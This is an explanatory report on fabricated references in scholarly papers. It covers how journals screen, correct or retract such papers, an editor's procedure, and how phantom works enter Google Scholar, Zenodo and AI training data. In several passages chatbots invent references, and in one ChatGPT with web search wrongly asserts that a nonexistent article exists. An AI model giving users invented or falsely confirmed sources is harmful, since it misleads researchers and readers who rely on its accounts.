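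Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that Veracity flags roughly ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions it screens for publishers as in published papers. This would suggest that publishers stop a large proportion of them before publication. However, Shockman's company sells this screening, and the figure counts flagged references, not confirmed fabrications.

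Both findings can be true because a journal can keep a fabricated reference out of print either by removing it from the paper or by rejecting the whole paper. The bioRxiv study includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it misses all papers that were rejected and never published.

A journal that never checks references can still have a lower rate of fabricated references in its published papers than in its submissions. Suppose it receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of which contain a fabricated reference, and publishes 200 papers. If most of those 100 are also weak in other ways, only two of them might be published. The share of papers with a fabricated reference would then fall from 10% of submissions to 1% of published papers, even though the journal removed no fabricated references from the papers it published.

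Rejection for other reasons probably explains only part of the drop. Springer Nature received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025 and published 539,000 primary research articles, about 17%. If papers that journals reject have 4.5 times the rate of those they accept, the same ratio as at arXiv, then even without reference checks, submissions as a whole would have nearly four times the rate of published papers. Something else would have to account for the remaining factor of two or three.

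Reference checks could partly explain why submissions were flagged more often than published papers. But Veracity also flags typing errors and wrong DOIs, and copy editors correct many of these before publication, which lowers the number of flags without removing fabricated references. The submissions may also have been more recent than the published papers, and fabricated references were becoming more common. The journals in the pilot programmes may also have received worse submissions than average.

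Even a real tenfold drop at each journal would not mean that 90% of fabricated references stay out of the literature, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If four journals reject a paper and a fifth publishes it, its fabricated reference appears in five submissions and only one publication, but it has still entered the literature.

Publishers could keep a record of submissions they reject for fabricated references and search for the same titles and authors a year later. They could then see how often other journals had published the papers and whether the fabricated references were still in them.

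## What to do about a fabricated reference in a published paper

A journal that finds a fabricated reference in a submission can send the paper back. After publication, readers may have already relied on the paper or copied its references, so the journal has to address the error publicly. Editors disagree about whether a fabricated reference calls for a correction or a retraction, and most of the affected papers that researchers have found so far have received neither.

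### One false reference in a dental journal

Early in 2026, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac, who studies how to spot fabricated papers, did not recognise the work it attributed to him.

The journal had published *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026) on 3 January. Its reference 11 listed "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science", by Cabanac and two colleagues, as a 2021 paper in *Nature*. The three did post a preprint that year with a longer title that begins with those words, but they never published it in a journal, and the DOI in the reference did not lead to it. The preprint is about odd wordings, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which suggest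 that someone used paraphrasing software to disguise copied text.

Duane and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could work out the carbon footprint of a dental practice. In their introduction, they warn that ChatGPT can invent references and cite a real paper on the subject. In the next paragraph, they cite the false reference to support a claim that ChatGPT may overlook little-used datasets or whole categories of environmental information.

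Cabanac reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The journal corrected it in March to cite his preprint. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the reference, which ChatGPT had suggested, did not affect the paper's conclusions. That seems right for the main result, because the team compared ChatGPT's estimates with those from its own spreadsheet, and the comparison would be the same without reference 11.

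The corrected reference leads to a real work, but that work doesn't support the sentence that cites it. It is a preprint from 2021, so it can't be evidence of the failings of ChatGPT, which came out a year later. The journal could have asked for a source about ChatGPT or had the claim removed.

Reference 18 in the original list also looks wrong. It credits the same six researchers as reference 19, "Pre-train, prompt, and predict", a well-known survey on prompting language models. Reference 18 has a different title, "Pre-train prompting for few-shot learning", but its link leads to the same survey. That wouldn't require a retraction, but an editor who had checked the whole list after Cabanac's report could have fixed this entry along with the one Cabanac reported.

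### What other journals did

*PNAS* went further and, on 6 July 2026, retracted a commentary it had published in September 2025 on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李想俣 and 梅宝, 2026) explains how the references went wrong. The commentary's two authors had the PMIDs of the works they wanted to cite, used Microsoft's Copilot to turn these numbers into formatted references, and submitted the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so published references do not appear in public databases.

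PubMed returns the record for a PMID in seconds, and reference managers can do this for a whole list. If their PMIDs were correct, the authors could presumably have rebuilt the true list in a few minutes, and the journal could have printed it as a correction.

But *PNAS* had a second reason to retract. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, and the journal bans AI-generated images unless the software is the subject of the research. The case therefore doesn't show what *PNAS* would do about bad references alone.

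In *Editors' Introduction*, Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026) describe how they handled false references in an article in their journal, *Disability Studies Quarterly*. After a reader reported being cited for something they hadn't written, the editors confirmed the error, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false references. They then saw in the article's history that the author had added all six after the first round of peer review, so the first reviewers couldn't have noticed them. The author admitted to using AI to generate references that would bolster the article. The editors retracted it within weeks of publication.

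A paper in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse had more serious faults and was still waiting for a decision a year later. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), five of its 17 references do not seem to exist, three more have wrong DOIs or links, and one is to a retracted paper. One of the five is a supposed 2019 *Nature* article, "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", credited to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Another names the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, but its DOI leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

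Six days after publication, the journal added an editor's note telling readers that there were concerns about the article, but not what they were. The journal's editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, was also the paper's last author. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "blind to the submission process", and that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. A publishing director at Springer Nature said the case was complex partly because Springer Nature publishes the journal but Tehran University of Medical Sciences owns it. In *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), Retraction Watch reported in November that the article was still unchanged.

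李想俣 and 梅宝 describe two further retractions, which the table includes.

| Journal | What was wrong | What the journal did | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal* | One false reference out of 23 | Corrected the reference | About two months |
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* | Six false references in 117 footnotes | Retracted the article | A few weeks |
| *China Population and Development Studies* | Some references invented by AI | Retracted the paper, at an author's request | About two months |
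| *Journal of Medical Ethics* | References found with AI and not checked, and signs of manipulated peer review | Retracted the paper | About eight months |
| *PNAS* | Most of the references false, and an AI-made figure | Retracted the commentary | Nine months |
| *DARU* | Five nonexistent works out of 17 references | Added an editor's note | Six days, with no further change in a year |

The outcomes don't match the proportion of false references. *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article in which about 5% of the footnotes were false, while the *DARU* paper, with 29%, stayed online. How quickly a journal acts seems to depend more on who has to decide. The editors of *Disability Studies Quarterly* had no stake in the article and could act alone. At *DARU*, the person who would normally decide had written the paper, and two organisations shared responsibility for the journal.

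That conflict of interest may not be unique. Retraction Watch's 21 November 2026 roundup includes a headline about a publisher's investigation of papers by a sports journal's editor-in-chief that contain fake references.

### Correction, expression of concern or retraction

A correction changes the paper and tells readers what changed. An expression of concern leaves the paper as it is but warns readers that the journal has doubts about it. A retraction tells readers not to rely on the paper, although the text normally stays online with a notice attached. Springer Nature also uses editor's notes, like the one at *DARU*, which are less formal than any of these.

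The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), to which most large publishers belong, advises editors on when to issue a correction, a retraction or an expression of concern. Under the 2019 edition of its retraction guidelines, an editor should consider retraction if there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether from a major error or fabricated data. Retraction is usually the wrong choice if the main findings still hold and a correction can fix the problem. An expression of concern suits cases where the evidence is inconclusive or the inquiry will take a long time. COPE updated the guidelines in 2025, so editors should use the current edition.

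Under these principles, journals would correct rather than retract most papers with a single fabricated reference, since an invented source for a background remark rarely makes the findings unreliable. But Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, the former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary published alongside the Lancet audit that journals should retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that every author takes responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

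The second reason is hard to reconcile with COPE's view that retraction exists to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Like arXiv's ban, it also depends on authors expecting to get caught.

Topaz would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. He gave Retraction Watch the example of the paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30. If only one or two incidental references are fabricated, he thinks a correction "may be more proportionate". David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results.

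About nine in ten of the papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references. Bauchner and Rivara would retract all of these papers, while Topaz would probably correct most. If Nature is right that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 are affected, applying Bauchner and Rivara's rule to all of science would require journals to retract at least 20,000 papers from that year alone. In 2023, a record year at the time, journals retracted just over 10,000 papers from all publication years.

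The strict rule is easier to apply because an editor only has to establish that the cited work doesn't exist. Under Topaz's rule, the editor also has to find each place where the paper cites that work and judge how much depends on it, which may require a specialist. Authors will nearly always say that the reference was incidental.

Dietterich makes a better argument for strictness when he defends arXiv's ban. He says that authors who miss something so easy to check have probably been careless elsewhere. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article has "zero trust" in any paper with a fabricated reference, because its authors can't have read what they cite. Chris Graf of Springer Nature partly agrees. He told Naddaf and Quill that his company corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable, but that hallucinated references more often reflect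 broader problems with the content.

Another reader replied that researchers have long cited real papers they had barely read or that don't support the claim, and have left out work that contradicts them. Journals don't routinely retract papers for this, although it can mislead readers more than an invented source for an uncontroversial remark. If citing an unread work were enough for retraction, journals would also have to retract much of the older literature.

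Topaz's rule is probably the best, with Graf's condition that the authors must show the rest of the paper is sound. One fabricated reference would then lead to a thorough check, not an automatic retraction. If the authors can't explain the reference, or the check finds many more, the editor no longer has good reason to trust the paper and should retract it.

Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must issue a public correction for a fabricated reference, even if the reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI. If the journal replaces the reference on its website without saying so, people who downloaded the earlier version won't know about the error and may keep copying it.

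Cabanac is more concerned with speed. He thinks papers with hallucinated references do not belong in the literature, and compares them to a plane with missing bolts. He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide between correction and retraction. A prompt notice would have helped readers of the *PNAS* commentary, which stood for nine months with mostly false references, although *PNAS* could only have acted once somebody noticed. An expression of concern is less useful in simple cases. At *Disability Studies Quarterly*, the retraction came only a few weeks after the reader's email, so an earlier notice would have added little.

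An early warning can also end up replacing a decision. The note on the *DARU* paper said that appropriate action would follow further investigation, but a year later readers still had only the note. A journal that publishes an expression of concern should give a date by which it expects to decide or at least report on progress.

### When a fabricated reference counts as misconduct

Retraction is a judgement about a paper, not about whether its author committed misconduct. A journal can retract a paper because of an honest mistake, and an author can commit misconduct in a paper that needs only a correction.

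In a March 2026 paper summarised by Naddaf and Quill, Resnik and Hosseini argued that some fabricated references amount to data fabrication, one of the most serious forms of misconduct. The cited works can serve as the data in a review article or a bibliometric study, which analyses publications. If the findings rest directly on works that don't exist, the researchers have reported data that nobody collected.

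A fabricated reference can change the result of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier trials. Suppose four real trials of equal size found that a drug reduced pain by an average of 2 points. Adding a nonexistent fifth trial of the same size, with a reduction of 7 points, raises the average to 3 and makes the drug look 50% more effective than it is. The 7 can't have come from a publication, so a person or a language model must have made it up. If the nonexistent trial is cited only as background in the introduction, the average remains 2.

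The argument therefore covers only a small part of the problem. It would not apply to Duane and colleagues' paper, because the false reference supported a remark in the introduction. Even in a review, it doesn't apply to every reference, since reviews also have introductions and methods sections.

Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct. She said that the definition of research misconduct includes intent, and that institutions, not journals or publishers, are responsible for deciding whether a case meets it. An author who didn't know a reference was false would seem to lack that intent.

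This reply is weaker than it sounds, at least in the United States. The federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless conduct as well as deliberate deception, but exclude honest error. Even without proof that an author meant to deceive anyone, an institution has to decide whether the author ignored an obvious risk, and people disagree about that. Topaz believes many authors in the audit made honest mistakes by not verifying what an AI tool had written. A Retraction Watch reader thought that label far too generous and wrote that failing to confirm that a reference is real "borders on reckless behavior".

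The answer may depend on what the author did to check. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references, checked the references in his own commentary and still almost published a false one. Calling that reckless would be harsh. Someone who pastes a chatbot's list into a finished review without opening any of the works has a much weaker defence, especially now that the problem is well known.

Institutions outside the journals have reached different results. After the retraction in *China Population and Development Studies*, the corresponding author stepped down as associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, and the university said that the first author, a doctoral student, would face its disciplinary procedure. *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia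 Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use, but Dignum disputed the claim about the references.

A journal doesn't need to wait for a ruling on anyone's conduct. An inquiry can take many months, but an editor can often find out in an afternoon whether a cited work exists.

### What has happened to the papers found so far

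By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit, which leaves about 45 with any kind of notice. Topaz's team based the percentage on sources including the Retraction Watch Database, which records retractions and other notices.

The figure shows how rarely anyone had dealt with the problem, but it doesn't show that publishers had refused to act. In most cases the publisher probably didn't know about the fabricated references until the audit uncovered them. Many of the papers were also only a few months old, and perhaps 250 need no notice because the audit flagged them wrongly. A follow-up a year after the audit would be a fairer test of the publishers, provided that Topaz's team sends them the list.

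All five publishers in Nature's analysis told Naddaf and Quill that they intended to investigate the flagged publications, and Taylor & Francis said its ethics team was already looking into some of them. The article does not name the 65 papers, so readers can't check whether each one now carries a notice. The publishers could resolve this by reporting how many they have corrected, retracted or cleared.

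Journals mostly learn about fabricated references from outsiders. At *Disability Studies Quarterly*, a reader or peer reviewer flagged every AI case that the editors identified or suspected. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, screens references from Crossref with his own software. He has manually checked more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs and reported them on PubPeer. These reports are public, but journals don't have to reply to them.

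Topaz's team recommends that publishers screen their published papers and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. The team also wants research-integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, which would show how journals treat them.

Even a crude search can find suspect papers. One commenter on Retraction Watch searched for reference entries that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, a 2025 materials science paper, had at least nine references that looked hallucinated. A publisher could run the same search on its own reference lists in minutes.

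A thorough screening would find far more cases than most editorial offices could handle at once. Reviews and meta-analyses should come first, because a fabricated reference can change their results and doctors may rely on them. Papers with several fabricated references should come next, since they are the most likely to have other faults.

### A procedure for editors

The cases above suggest the following order of work for an editor who receives a report about a published paper.

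1. Decide who should handle it. If the editor is an author of the paper, or works closely with one, somebody independent has to take over. If a university or society owns the journal, it should agree with the publisher at the start on who makes the final decision.

2. Confirm the report by hand, in the same three steps as Nature's reporters. Save a dated copy of the journal's contents page, because the authors may dispute the finding later. If the archive is out of reach, call the work unverified, not fabricated.

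3. Check every other reference in the paper. This took the editors of *Disability Studies Quarterly* from one false reference to six. Then compare the submitted manuscript with each revision to see when the false references appeared. If they came in after peer review, the reviewers' approval says nothing about them.

4. Write to all the authors, not only the corresponding one. Ask for a copy of each missing work and an account of how the reference got into the paper, and set a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The tone should be neutral, since the authors may have copied the reference in good faith or may be able to produce a work that no index lists.

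5. Check whatever the authors send back. A replacement has to exist, and it has to support the sentence that cites it. If no real source supports the sentence, the authors should withdraw the claim along with the reference.

6. Warn readers if the decision will take more than about a month. An expression of concern should list the references in question, so that nobody relies on them or copies them in the meantime.

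7. Choose the notice according to what the false references support and how well the authors can vouch for the rest. The table gives a starting point.

| What the editor finds | Suggested notice |
|---|---|
| The authors meant a real work and described it wrongly | Correction with the right details |
| One or two nonexistent works cited as background, with a credible explanation and no other problems | Correction that removes the references and any claim left without support |
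| Nonexistent works among the data of a review or meta-analysis | Retraction |
| Many nonexistent works, or authors who can't explain them | Retraction |
| Signs of a paper mill or of manipulated peer review | Retraction, and a check of other papers by the same authors |

8. Publish the notice with a link to and from the paper. It should identify each false reference and give the cause if the authors have explained it. A notice that mentions only "errors in the reference list" doesn't tell a reader which works to disregard.

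9. Refer possible misconduct to the authors' institution, with the saved evidence. This applies above all if the false references served as data, or if an author invented them knowingly or made no attempt to check them. The notice doesn't have to wait for the institution's reply.

10. Tell the scholars whose names appear on the nonexistent works. On 31 March 2026, the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six, apologised and told them about the retraction. One of them was Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, who told Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) that most hallucinated references are probably never discovered. Cabanac learned about his only because Google Scholar happened to send an alert. A scholar who knows about a false reference can remove the work from online profiles and watch for other papers that copy it. Some may have to do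 this more than once. Before the *DARU* paper, a report on research integrity for the Australian government had credited Oransky and his cofounder Adam Marcus with a book chapter that they didn't write.

11. Thank the person who reported the problem, tell them the outcome, and then close the gap that let the reference through. Brune and colleagues now require a DOI link for every cited work that has one, so that copy editors can check it with a click. Because their false references arrived during revision, the check has to cover the final version as well as the first submission.

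## How works that do not exist enter scholarly indexes and AI training data

Correcting or retracting a paper does not remove its false references from indexes that have already processed it. By then, an index may have an entry for the nonexistent work, and authors or chatbots that find the entry may treat it as proof that the work exists.

### From a reference to an index entry

A phantom work gets into an index in these steps:

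1. A journal publishes a paper with a fabricated reference.
2. The publisher deposits the reference list with Crossref, or a search engine's crawler reads it from the web page or PDF.
3. The index's software compares each reference with the works it already holds, allowing for initials, abbreviated journal names and typing errors.
4. If nothing matches, some indexes create an entry from the reference alone.
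5. Each further paper with the same reference adds to the entry's citation count.
6. An author searches for the title, finds an entry with dozens of citations, and cites it too.

Google Scholar lists these entries among its ordinary search results and marks them "[CITATION]". Google Scholar's *Search Help* describes them as articles that other articles have cited but Google hasn't found online. They usually have no link or abstract, and readers can hide them by unticking a box. Tay, who explains how the main indexes differ, suspects that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers have cited a work.

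| Index | What happens to a reference that matches no work | Where a reader would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Gets its own entry and citation count | Ordinary search results |
| Web of Science | Stays searchable as a reference | A separate search of cited references |
| Scopus | Becomes a "secondary document" | A separate list |
| OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Apparently gets no entry | Nowhere, unless the software links it to the wrong work |
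| Crossref | Stays in the citing paper's record | That paper's record |

Linking to the wrong work is itself a problem because it credits a real work with a citation it didn't receive. Google Scholar seems to have done this with the false reference in the dental journal, since Naddaf and Quill report that it alerted Cabanac to a citation of his own work.

These entries can mislead even authors who look up their references. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found references they could not verify in 69 of more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields. They warn that many researchers assume a paper exists if it appears in Google Scholar. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at the ACL 2024 conference. The named authors had presented no such paper, and the study found none with a similar title.

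Phantom works collected citations long before chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) describes an article that someone made up to illustrate Elsevier's preferred reference format. Nearly 400 articles in Web of Science cited it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) put the count at over 500. Many of the citing authors presumably forgot to delete the sample from a template, so a high citation count doesn't show that anyone has seen the work, or even meant to cite it.

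### More entries that match no real publication

Zhao and colleagues, who audited 111 million references, also searched Google Scholar for traces of unmatched works. They counted a reference as a "citation-only entry" if it matched no real publication but Google Scholar had either a "[CITATION]" entry for it or another paper containing its exact title. Their share rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections. In the charts in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the share runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.45% of references for bioRxiv, 0.6% to 1.1% for PubMed Central, and up to about 5% for SSRN.

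Most of these entries probably describe real works, such as books and articles in regional journals. Even the lowest rate on the PubMed Central chart is about twice the 0.27% of references that the researchers estimate to be hallucinated. The evidence for phantom works is therefore the rise in the rate since 2024, not its level. A work needs only one mention to be counted, so the measure can show that phantom works are getting into Google Scholar but not that other authors are copying them.

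The audit is also partly circular, since it accepted some works only because other papers cited them. A work qualified if Google Scholar had a "[CITATION]" entry for it with at least three citations, or showed its quoted title in at least three records. Zhao and colleagues chose this threshold to exclude a phantom work listed in Google Scholar only because of the paper that first cited it, but Elsevier's sample reference would have passed easily.

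This makes the audit's total too low, and the error grows as phantom works spread. The researchers found the same trend with a threshold of two citations, but that doesn't rule out the error, because two papers can copy the same phantom work. Their hand check couldn't reveal the problem either, because the eight students searched only for unmatched references, 100 from each collection, and not for phantom works the software had already accepted. Checking a sample of the references accepted only because other papers cited them would show how many were false.

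Other audits risk the same mistake. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a check of 136,471 articles. The check also used Google Scholar, as the last of four databases. Its first step was weaker still, because it accepted any DOI that existed in Crossref, even one belonging to a different work. A fabricated reference with a real article's DOI would have passed before the software searched for its title.

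### An article that Ben Williamson never wrote

Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh studies datafication, the growing use of data to manage schools and other parts of life. In December 2025, Williamson was editing a journal when a manuscript arrived that cited "Education governance and datafication". The manuscript listed it as a 2021 article by Williamson in the *European Educational Research Journal*, volume 20, pages 279 to 296. Williamson had published in that journal and on those subjects, but had not written the article.

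When Williamson searched the web for the title, as described in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the first result listed Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva as the authors. It gave the year as 2022 and named a different journal, *Education and Information Technologies*, volume 27, pages 3515 to 3531. The two have written together, but never for that journal. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) also calls the work a "phantom article".

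Tay found 43 citations of this phantom work in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay suspects human error produced at least some of the references. But Tay also notes these papers come from very poor sources and may have false dates. A paper from 2019 could hardly cite an article from 2021 or 2022, so either its date is wrong or it cited another version of the phantom work.

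*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) examined 137 papers that came up in Google Scholar and Google searches for the phantom work. It found duplicate references in nearly 30% of cases, so most of the versions seem to have differed. People who copy a reference usually keep its journal, year and page numbers, while a model that makes up the reference afresh may generate different ones each time.

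Copying probably explains fewer of the 43 citations than a single Google Scholar entry suggests, because Google Scholar may have combined several versions of the reference. Models rarely invent the same title twice, but this title joins two of Williamson's research subjects, so different chatbots could plausibly have invented it independently.

The phantom work can also look real outside Google Scholar. Tay explains that some publishers' platforms add a library link to every reference. Clicking it can open what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to order the nonexistent article from another library.

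### Invented authors and real DOIs

A false work can also enter an index without any paper citing it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, studied the names that language models tend to give to invented experts. They gave each of several models 30 prompts asking for one such expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Newer Claude models used these names less often.

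Brzozowski, who works at Samsung, and Chung, who is also at the University of Warsaw, then searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI registered with DataCite. They searched for two journal names that had appeared alongside the invented authors, but not for the authors themselves. Of the 1,661 records they found, six were real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were attributed to journals that the researchers concluded did not exist. These records were dated 2020 to 2023, but DataCite had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

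Brzozowski and Chung call all 1,655 records "ghost-authored", but only 77, less than 5%, are credited to Vasquez. None of the other most frequent names was a favourite in the tests. The evidence against the remaining records is therefore mainly the journals and the pattern of uploads. The gap between publication and upload dates doesn't prove deception by itself, because a researcher who uploads a 2021 article in 2026 leaves the same gap. The journals are stronger evidence, because their websites issue DOIs that nobody has registered, and one claims the ISSN (a journal's identification number) of an established Chinese journal.

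A reference to one of these records would pass the first step of Nature's manual check, because the DOI leads to a page with the right title. The paper exists as an uploaded file, but its journal, date and probably its author are false. A checker who doubts such a record can check DataCite for the DOI's registration date, which the uploader can't change, and search for the journal separately.

In May 2026 Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung saw no sign that real papers were citing them. But any index that collects records from DataCite could add them. Semantic Scholar already lists two papers credited to Elara Voss, a name that GPT models tend to produce.

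### What AI search tools find

A chatbot with web search can mistake citations of a phantom work for evidence that the work exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, to find the article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva. The chatbot answered that the article existed and linked to a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a post on the social network Bluesky that exposed the article as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt. This is direct evidence of the problem, but only one person tested one phantom work, and later models may do better.

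The preprint on the Williamson article also looked at ten AI-generated essays about datafication and school governance. Of the references in these essays, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom work. A phantom work can therefore reappear in new AI text, though the match doesn't show how this happened. The model could have found a paper that cited the work, learned the reference in training, or combined the same details again.

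Google blocks most automated searches, so chatbots probably don't usually find Google Scholar's own entries. Tay thinks the information may reach them through library systems, reference managers and academic social networks. Chatbots can also read the citing papers directly, so hiding the entries in Google Scholar would protect human readers more than chatbots.

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind are safer because they mostly search Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or similar collections, which don't seem to create entries from references alone. The tools could still retrieve the Zenodo papers if those collections add them.

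### What models may learn in training

The evidence that models learn phantom works from published papers is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues argue that models train on the same open-access papers that the audit covered, so future models will learn today's hallucinated references. They did not measure this, and instead cite a 2024 study which found that models' output deteriorates when they train on text generated by earlier models.

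That comparison is loose, because generated text makes up much or all of the training data in such experiments. Zhao and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the references in each of their four collections were hallucinated in August 2025. A model could therefore learn to write worse references in general only if a small share of bad examples had a large effect, and nobody has shown that it does.

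A model might still memorise a particular phantom work. Tay thinks this is unlikely because each one makes up a tiny part of the training data, but knows of no study that has tested it. Naser found that models without search mostly name highly cited works, which offers some indirect support for Tay's view. A phantom work with 43 citations is probably too obscure for a model to memorise, but Elsevier's sample reference, with over 500, might not be.

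That sample would make a good test of memorisation because it spread before ChatGPT and has a known origin. Researchers could turn off web search, ask models for works on scientific writing, and count how often the models name it. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested almost never reproduced a published fabrication. This is some evidence against memorisation, but many of those fabrications may have been too recent to be in the training data.

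There is better evidence that an invented name can pass from one model to another. In earlier work, Brzozowski and colleagues examined models that had received extra training on text written by Claude Sonnet. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" appeared repeatedly in material on five unrelated subjects, because Claude had often used it for invented experts. But the developers had deliberately trained these models on AI-written text that repeated the name many times. A false reference in a handful of papers would affect a model much less.

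### What index operators can do

The easiest remedy is clearer labels for entries based only on references. Google Scholar already marks them "[CITATION]", but that means little to most readers. A plain statement such as "43 papers cite this work, but Google has found no copy" would be more useful.

A stronger warning would harm authors whose works are real. Harzing points out in *Stray citations* that most books, book chapters and software have the same "[CITATION]" mark, including two of Harzing's more highly cited works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the marked entries describe phantom works. A warning that the work "may not exist" would then appear on a real work 19 times out of 20, and readers would soon ignore it. Hiding all these entries by default would be worse, because many real books would become hard to find.

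Google Scholar could instead limit the warning to works that it should be able to find. If it indexes every article in volume 27 of *Education and Information Technologies* except the one credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, that article almost certainly doesn't exist. This would avoid flagging real books, or real articles in poorly indexed journals, that Google Scholar lacks, but it would also miss invented books.

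Operators could also attach integrity flags to papers with fabricated references and share the flags with other databases. This would help chatbots as well as people, because chatbots often find phantom works through the papers that cite them. But a flag can damage an author's reputation, so someone has to check it and hear appeals. In the first audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, every reference identified as a phantom was a false alarm, so an index that automatically published results like these would accuse many innocent authors. Flagging only papers that journals have corrected or retracted for this reason would be safer, but it would currently miss nearly all cases because journals have issued so few notices.

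If an index removed a confirmed phantom work, its software could recreate the entry whenever it processed another paper that cited the work. To prevent this, the operator would need to keep a list of phantom works and compare new entries with their authors, journals and page numbers as well as their titles. If it compared only titles, the index might also remove a real article later published as "Education Governance and Datafication".

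Deleting the entry also makes it harder to find the papers that need correcting. Williamson traced the phantom article using Google Scholar's list of papers that cite it, and editors would need the same list. It would be better to keep the entry, label the work as nonexistent, and stop counting its citations. The label would also warn authors who search for the title.

Google Scholar's current procedure for correcting errors is poorly suited to phantom works. Google tells people to report an error to the website that supplied the record, and says corrections usually take six to nine months, or even a year or longer. A phantom work has no website of its own, so Williamson would have to contact the publishers of all the papers that cite it. A way to report phantom works directly to Google would be much faster, but Google would have to check each report because someone could try to remove a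 rival's real but obscure book.

Zenodo needs different measures because its false records come from uploads. It could show the registration date beside the claimed publication date, check whether the journal exists, and review accounts that upload dozens of papers a day. These checks would delay some honest users, such as a small journal without an ISSN that uploads all its old issues at once.
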